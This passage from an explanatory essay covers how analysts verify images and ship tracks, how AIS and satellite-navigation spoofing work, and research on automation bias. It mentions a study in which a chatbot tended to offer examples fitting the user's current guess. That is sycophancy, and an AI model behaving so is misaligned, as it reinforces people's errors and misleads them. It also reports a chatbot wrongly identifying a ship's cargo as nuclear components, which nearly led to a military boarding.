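5. A viewer's software recomputes the hashes, checks the signature, and checks whether the certificate comes from an issuer it trusts.

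If someone changes the image data with ordinary software and leaves the old record attached, the hashes no longer match. Editing software that supports the standard instead adds a new signed record that lists the changes, such as a crop, and refers to the original picture and its record. The original signature remains in the history but covers only the original image. A viewer without the original file has to trust the editing software's record of the changes.

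A screenshot doesn't keep the original picture's record, and many websites remove the record when they compress a picture. Some systems add an invisible watermark so that software can look up a lost record in a database, but this works only if the watermark survives and someone has kept the record.

A missing signature is weak evidence of forgery, because most existing cameras don't sign their pictures and a genuine photograph may have lost its signed record as it was passed along. It is stronger evidence if the supposed source always signs its images, as a satellite company could choose to do. Customers who received an unsigned image under that company's name would have good reason to ask for the original.

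A valid signature can also give false confidence. It shows that a particular key signed a particular file. That is evidence of the picture's origin only if the camera protects the key and signs only pictures it took. In September 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for its Z6III camera after a photographer got the camera to sign an image that contained a picture from another source. The recorded time and place are only as reliable as the camera's clock and navigation receiver. Someone could also photograph a forged image on a high-quality screen, and the camera would sign the result.

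Even a perfect signing system would accept a photograph of a staged scene. If the crew stacked real pumps on the *Corvina*'s deck and photographed them with a signing camera, every hash would match and the certificate would be valid. The camera would record only the light that reached its lens, not what was in the hold or who had arranged the scene.

### How false ship tracks are made

International rules require most large cargo ships to carry a transponder for the Automatic Identification System (AIS). The transponder broadcasts the ship's identity, position, speed and dimensions by radio, mainly to prevent collisions. The standard messages have no digital signature, so a receiver can't confirm who sent them or whether they are true.

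This leaves several ways to create a false track. A crew can feed false coordinates into its own transponder or enter another ship's identity number. Someone on shore can broadcast messages in the ship's name. A forger may not need a radio, because some tracking websites accept data from volunteers' receivers over the internet, and a volunteer could send in messages that no ship transmitted. In June 2021 tracking sites showed a British and a Dutch warship approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, while webcams showed both moored in Odesa.

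The crew may also be the victim. A satellite-navigation receiver works out its position by timing signals from at least four satellites. For each satellite i, it uses

ρᵢ = ‖x − sᵢ‖ + c · b

where ρᵢ is the apparent distance, x is the receiver's position, sᵢ is the satellite's position, c is the speed of light and b is the error in the receiver's clock. A nearby transmitter can imitate the satellites with stronger signals and shift their timing. A shift of one millionth of a second changes an apparent distance by 300 metres. The receiver then calculates a false position, and an honest transponder broadcasts it.

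The positions of neighbouring ships help distinguish the two cases. In June 2017, navigation systems on about 20 ships in the Black Sea showed the ships at an airport, which pointed to interference across the whole area. If the *Corvina*'s reported position jumps while nearby ships report normal positions, the cause is more likely to be its crew or someone using its name.

Satellites offer a separate check on the positions that ships broadcast. Radar satellites send out microwaves and record the echoes, so they can detect steel ships at night and through cloud. Optical satellites need daylight and a clear sky but show more detail, such as cranes and hatch covers. Software uses the broadcasts just before and after the satellite passed to estimate where each ship should have been at that moment, then checks the image for a ship there. If there is none nearby, that suggests the broadcast position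 was false.

The reverse case, a ship in the image with no matching broadcast, is weaker evidence of deception because silent ships are common. A 2024 study led by the non-profit Global Fishing Watch estimated that 21–30% of transport and energy vessel activity was missing from public tracking systems.

### Checking the *Corvina*'s reported position

In this invented example, the ship *Corvina* is 140 metres long and can sail at 15 knots. A port authority's radar and cameras recorded it leaving harbour at 22:00. At 10:00 the next morning, it broadcast a position 130 nautical miles from the harbour, on the route to its declared destination. The ship could have reached that position by averaging 10.8 knots.

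A radar satellite passes over at 10:00. The analyst's software searches for an echo within two kilometres of the reported position and finds none. The margin allows for gaps between broadcasts and for a radar imaging effect that can make a moving ship appear several hundred metres from its true position. The sea is calm and other ships of similar size show up clearly, so the *Corvina* is almost certainly not there.

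The same image contains three ships that match no broadcast. The analyst compares each one's length with the *Corvina*'s and calculates the slowest average speed at which it could have come from the port:

| Unidentified ship | Length in radar image | Shortest route from port | Minimum average speed | Could it be the *Corvina*? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| A | 60 m | 110 nautical miles | 9.2 knots | No, too short |
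| B | 145 m | 150 nautical miles | 12.5 knots | Yes |
| C | 150 m | 230 nautical miles | 19.2 knots | No, too far away |

Length measurements from a coarse radar image can be wrong by tens of metres, but not by enough for a 60-metre ship to be the *Corvina*. Ship B is the best candidate, though many cargo ships are about that long and the *Corvina* might be outside the image. The analyst has good evidence that the broadcast is false but only a lead on the ship's real position. A detailed optical image of ship B would show whether its cranes and hatches match those of the *Corvina*.

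To pass all three checks, the owner would need to control more than a transponder. Something that looks like a 140-metre ship would have to be at the reported position when the satellite passed. The false track would also have to start from the last position the service had verified and require no more speed than the ship can reach. A barge with metal reflectors might produce a convincing echo in a coarse radar image, but an optical satellite image would probably show that it was a barge.

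A sister ship would work much better. The two ships could meet out of sight of satellites and coastal radar and exchange identity numbers. The sister ship would then sail the declared route as the *Corvina*, while the real *Corvina* sailed elsewhere under the sister's name, so it would leave no unexplained radar echo. The owner would need a second ship of the right size, a cooperative crew, and knowledge of when the service was watching. That is easier to find out for satellites whose orbits are public than for a patrol aircraft.

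The checks also depend on the port's record. If the owner bribed someone to falsify the departure time, the analyst would calculate the wrong range of possible positions and might rule out the real ship. For example, moving the recorded departure from 22:00 to 01:00 would raise ship B's minimum average speed from 12.5 to 16.7 knots, and the analyst would eliminate it.

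## What human analysts catch and miss

The analyst who checked the *Corvina*'s broadcast position had a reason to doubt it, and had a radar image and a port record to check it against. Someone reviewing an AI-written report may have only a few minutes and no evidence beyond the report itself. Intelligence services still treat human review as the last safeguard, though few have published figures on how often it works.

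### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (CNN, 18 September) that the report was false and that the military had prepared to act on it.

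Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's manifest, which the analyst had received from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii. The chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear components. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

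According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, armed U.S. personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the report on its cargo. They discovered that an AI system had helped produce the report and had misidentified the cargo, and they called off the operation. The ship continued its voyage.

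CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* adds that nobody has disclosed which checks the report went through before it circulated. The accounts differ on how the chatbot got the classified material. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says the analyst supplied it, while Hindustan Times describes the chatbot as drawing on government holdings. If the analyst supplied it, the analyst already had the evidence needed to catch the mistake.

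Many outlets carried the story, including the news agency AFP, whose version appeared in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). All of them relied on CNN, which relied on four anonymous people, so the later articles do not independently confirm the story. The Pentagon has not confirmed the incident. In The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, a defence official said that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports and is committed to "rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs".

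The case shows how review can fail and then succeed. It is not an example of a successful deception, because no account mentions an adversary. The second use of AI probably made the error harder to notice. A chatbot's answer looks less in need of checking in the standard format than in a chat window, because the format suggests that a service has already checked it.

The late check succeeded because the underlying intelligence did not support the report. When someone plants a falsehood, the underlying intelligence may support the report. If the *Corvina*'s owner forged a manifest to get a competitor's ship boarded, a reviewer who traced the claim back to the manifest would find that they matched. The reviewer would also have to ask who wrote the manifest and whether anything outside the owner's control supported it.

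The case is also a poor guide to how often review works, because people learned of it only after somebody caught the mistake. One of CNN's sources said similar hallucinations had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community.

### How people respond to wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested it by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft. Participants gave an answer, saw a suggestion from a human or AI decision aid, and could then change their answer.

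People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge tended to trust it too much, and the bias levelled off among those with the most. People also responded to the difficulty of the task and to how competent the researchers said the aid was. The experiment compared people who already differed in knowledge, so it doesn't prove that a short course would make an analyst more credulous. The participants were also members of the public, and their simple recognition task was very different from weighing five sources on a ship's cargo.

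Language models can cause the same problem with reasoning. Defense One described a January 2026 Wharton study, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, on what its researchers call "cognitive surrender". Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong, and secretly controlled whether an AI assistant gave good or bad advice. In the first experiment, access to the assistant raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when its advice was right and lowered it by 15 points when its advice was wrong. Paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback improved their scores, but their accuracy still depended on whether the advice was right.

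These figures help explain why people keep using an assistant that sometimes misleads them. If its advice is right with probability q, the average change in accuracy is

25q − 15(1 − q) = 40q − 15 percentage points

This is positive whenever q is above 37.5%, so an assistant that was right only half the time would still improve the average score. But an adversary chooses which questions to attack. The *Corvina*'s owner needs the assistant to be wrong about one ship, and an analyst who has found it useful on 200 other questions has good reason to trust it on that one.

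Professional training doesn't reliably prevent this. The closest published trials come from other fields, because hardly any have tested intelligence analysts working with language models:

- **Doctors:** Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six cases to diagnose with ChatGPT's help. All of them had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. One group received sound advice throughout and scored 84.9%. The other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases and scored 73.3%. The gap was 14 points after adjustment, and was presumably wider on the three altered cases.
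- **Radiologists:** Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from about 80% to 20%. Very experienced readers did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.
- **Consultants:** Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, gave management consultants a business problem whose solution required them to combine interview notes with a spreadsheet. About 84% solved it without AI, compared with 60–70% of those who used GPT-4.

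The consultants' task most resembles intelligence analysis because the answer depended on noticing that one kind of evidence changed the meaning of another. Newer models would probably solve that problem, but they would still fail at others, including those where the evidence itself is false.

A chatbot can also reinforce the analyst's own mistake. In a February 2026 Princeton paper cited by Defense One, *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to discover a hidden rule about numbers. An ordinary chatbot tended to offer examples that fitted the person's current guess, which made people more confident and less likely to find the rule. People who saw random examples that obeyed the rule discovered it about five times as often. An analyst who asks a chatbot for evidence that the *Corvina* is carrying pumps risks the same result, even if nobody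 has planted false evidence.

*LLMs in the SOC* (2025), a study of analysts at work, is somewhat more reassuring. It examined 3,090 queries that 45 cybersecurity analysts sent to a language model over ten months. The analysts mostly asked the model to explain technical commands or improve their wording, and made the important decisions themselves. But explanations can also influence decisions, and the study did not measure how many wrong explanations the analysts noticed.

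### Recognising machine-written reports

In *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models* (2021), Ranade and colleagues tested whether ten threat hunters could recognise fake source documents. Palmieri and colleagues cite this experiment in their review. The researchers trained GPT-2 on genuine descriptions of security threats, then had it write new endings for the openings of real reports. The threat hunters labelled a mixture of genuine and generated texts as true or false.

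The analysts accepted nearly four-fifths of the fakes and about three-quarters of the genuine reports. Their judgments were therefore no better than guessing, although they worked in the field and knew the vocabulary. But the texts were short and had no links or authors, so the analysts had little to investigate. In normal work they could have looked up the software flaw or contacted the publisher.

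The result is more worrying because the model was GPT-2, which often contradicts itself within a few paragraphs. Current models rarely do. A service shouldn't expect an analyst to spot a forgery by its style, especially now that many honest authors use language models too. The useful evidence is outside the text, in the publisher's record, the date of the page and the physical events the text describes.

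### Procedures that changed behaviour

#### Links to the original records

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025), 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. They were more likely to accept the model's answer when it included an explanation, whether the answer was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave links to sources.

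The links help because a reader can compare the claim with the source. In the Chinese ship case, a link from the cargo claim to the relevant line of the manifest would have let a commander's staff check the claim much earlier. Links help less against a forgery. Five links to five pages controlled by the *Corvina*'s owner could even increase a reader's confidence, so the display should show who controls each source as well as where to find it.

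#### Judging first

An analyst who records a provisional judgment before seeing the AI's answer can compare the two. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this method and two others for making people think before accepting advice, asking 199 participants to choose healthier ingredients for meals. Together, the three methods reduced acceptance of wrong advice more than explanations did, but participants liked the most effective designs least.

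*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022), a study of 19 veterinary radiologists, found a drawback to making a judgment before seeing the AI's. Radiologists who recorded their own findings first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. The extra step did not make the task take longer. Judging first seems to protect an analyst's independence, which helps when the AI is wrong but is harmful when the AI is right about something the analyst missed.

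Analysts also can't form their own first opinion on 6 million pages a day. A service could require one for the few judgments that might lead to a boarding or a strike, and have the analyst read the most important records before opening the AI's summary.

#### Showing disagreement

Kim and colleagues also found that people relied less on wrong answers when the accompanying explanation contradicted itself. Software can make use of this by showing conflicts to analysts. For the *Corvina*, it could put the dockworker's account next to the press article and leave the contradiction for the analyst to resolve.

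In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness — Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*, Si and colleagues (2023) had 80 online workers check factual claims. A single explanation from a model made the work faster but misled people when the model was wrong. Showing them an argument for and an argument against each claim reduced this problem, but did not make them significantly more accurate than people who only read the pages a search engine had found. This is a reason not to add more AI text when the analyst could read the evidence.

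A second reviewer is a more traditional way to introduce disagreement. In *Automation Bias and Errors*, Skitka and colleagues (2000) found that two-person crews in a flight simulation were just as likely as people working alone to follow a wrong automated instruction when other instruments contradicted it. Two people who read the same screen can make the same mistake, so a second reviewer should start from the original records.

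#### Planted test cases

People are bad at finding things they rarely see. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for objects in images that resembled airport baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A reviewer who has approved hundreds of accurate AI summaries has much the same difficulty noticing a rare inaccurate one.

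Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested a remedy with 24 people operating a simulated spacecraft life-support system. Those who saw the automated adviser fail during training later checked its recommendations more thoroughly than those who had only been told it could fail. The sample was small, but the result supports giving analysts experience with wrong output instead of a general warning.

A service could extend this to daily work by inserting known errors into a small share of AI drafts, then removing them before release. Some should be unsupported claims, like the one about the Chinese ship, and others should cite convincing forgeries, because reviewers who catch the first kind may still miss the second. The tests would also let services estimate their reviewers' catch rate, which they currently can't do. If reviewers caught 35 of 50 planted errors, the estimate would be 70%, give or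 take about 13 percentage points. The main danger is that a planted error is left in a released report, so somebody outside the review team must keep a list of the errors and block release until all of them are removed.

All these trials measured resistance to mistakes or random errors. None had an adversary who knew the procedure and prepared documents to get past it.

### Rules for AI-assisted reports

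Neither ICD 203, the US rules on analytic standards, nor the December 2024 standard on citing AI-generated material settles how much checking an AI-generated claim needs before somebody acts on it.

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* on 5 June 2026, replacing a memorandum from the Biden administration. The new memorandum promises to speed up AI deployment "while maintaining rigorous oversight". Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI* summarises its four aims as adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Agencies must remove barriers to AI, adapt products from many suppliers, and test systems for security and reliability. The systems must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum also directs two federal bodies to issue further policy on how agencies govern their use of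 AI.

Commentators disagree about how much has changed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the memo as a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the civil-liberties group EPIC, says the memo pays only lip service to constitutional rights and privacy.

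Nguyen and Horowitz are more favourable in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*. Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, argues that the memo requires both speed and safeguards, with testing before deployment and monitoring afterwards. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official and co-author of the aircraft experiment, sees more continuity than change in the memo and welcomes its emphasis on commanders' responsibility, but doubts that everyone will trust this White House to carry it out.

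These safeguards apply mainly to systems and the people in charge of them. A chatbot could pass every reliability test and still misidentify one ship's cargo. Accountability gives a commander a reason to ask for checks, but not a method for carrying them out.

Sources told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools under different rules, with no single standard for verifying what the tools produce, Hindustan Times reports. One source said there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or friendly fire, according to The Daily Beast's account of the CNN report. The sources are anonymous, and individual commands may have good rules of their own. But a report passed from one command to another loses much of its value if the recipient doesn't know which checks the sender made.

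A short common rule could require every report to state where AI contributed to a judgment, name the person who checked each important claim against its original record, and list any claims nobody checked. In the ship case, officials learned only at the last moment that a chatbot had been involved.

### Speed against checking

Officials who favour rapid adoption of AI have a serious argument. GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports a growing view in the White House that security agencies are adopting it too slowly. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune* relays the reasoning from CNN's story that AI can help commanders decide faster, and that the United States can't risk falling behind if it might one day fight China. Analysts also miss threats in material that nobody has time to read, and the press rarely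 reports those failures as near misses.

The Pentagon has acted on this view. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 strategy aims to give 3 million military and civilian staff access to leading AI models at all classification levels. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million people used GenAI.mil, the department's platform, within five months.

Critics argue that the same pressure weakens review. According to Știrile ProTV, some older intelligence officials, including supporters of AI, told CNN that AI had pushed analysts to produce and share information faster. One source said that "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster," and several said that younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without questioning them enough.

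Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for investigations by inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs. In a letter quoted in Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, they say agencies have put faster adoption and "experimentation" ahead of effective governance. They want investigators to find out whether there have been other serious failures that the public doesn't know about. That would help address the biggest weakness in the evidence, which is that nobody outside government can compare the number of errors caught with the number missed.

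The letter's other example is less clearly about AI. It cites reports that a targeting platform relied on outdated geographical data in a strike on Minab, in Iran. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans for the missile strike, which hit an elementary school and killed more than 150 people. The concern about review remains even if humans were to blame. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. He also said that targeting had withered as a career and that he could barely fill the jobs as early as 2017.

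The two sides partly disagree about whether checking takes too long. In the ship case it evidently didn't, because officials found the error after the aircraft had taken off and still had time to stop the boarding. A commander under missile attack may not have that much time. It makes more sense to base the amount of checking on the harm a mistake would do and the time left to act than to check every report at the same speed.

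### The cost of distrust

An intelligence service can also do harm by rejecting true information. In 1964 Yuri Nosenko, a Soviet intelligence officer, defected to the United States and said that the KGB had not recruited Lee Harvey Oswald, President Kennedy's assassin. Some CIA officers thought that Moscow had sent him to mislead them. They gave little weight to his accurate information and treated contradictions in his story as proof of a plot, and the agency held him in harsh confinement for about three years. It later accepted him as a genuine defector, though a few former officers continued to dispute this.

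Warnings about false information can produce the same reaction on a smaller scale. *Prominent Misinformation Interventions Reduce Misperceptions but Increase Scepticism* (Hoes et al., 2024) tested fact-checks, media-literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three reduced belief in false claims, but also in true ones.

AI fact-checkers can make people's judgement worse. In *Fact-Checking Information from Large Language Models Can Decrease Headline Discernment*, DeVerna and colleagues (2024) showed more than 2,000 Americans political headlines with a language model's verdicts on their accuracy. The model correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but its verdicts did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones. People were also less likely to believe true headlines that the model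 labelled false.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study such judgments, separates a reviewer's skill from their level of suspicion. If H is the share of fakes the reviewer rejects and F is the share of genuine reports they reject, skill is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means that the reviewer can't tell the two apart. The threat hunters in Ranade's experiment scored slightly below that.

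Suppose an invented office receives 1,000 reports, of which 20 are fakes. Its reviewers start with a d′ of 1.28. A stern warning makes them more suspicious but no more skilful, while access to original records and ownership details raises their d′ to 2.5:

| Reviewers | Fakes rejected, out of 20 | Genuine reports rejected, out of 980 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before the warning | 10 | 98 |
| After the warning | 14 | 220 |
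| With better evidence instead | 16 | 49 |

The warning catches four more fakes and throws away 122 more genuine reports. One of those could be the dockworker's.

A reviewer doesn't have to choose between believing a report and discarding it. Let M be the harm from ignoring a true report and W the harm from acting on a false one. Acting does less expected harm than ignoring the report when the probability that it is true exceeds

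W / (W + M)

If wrongly boarding a foreign ship would be nine times as harmful as letting a real shipment through, the threshold for boarding is 90%. A wasted satellite pass does far less harm. If it does one-fiftieth as much as a missed shipment, the threshold for requesting one is about 2%. An analyst who gives the dockworker's account a 30% chance of being true should therefore advise against boarding the *Corvina*, but keep the report and request the satellite pass.
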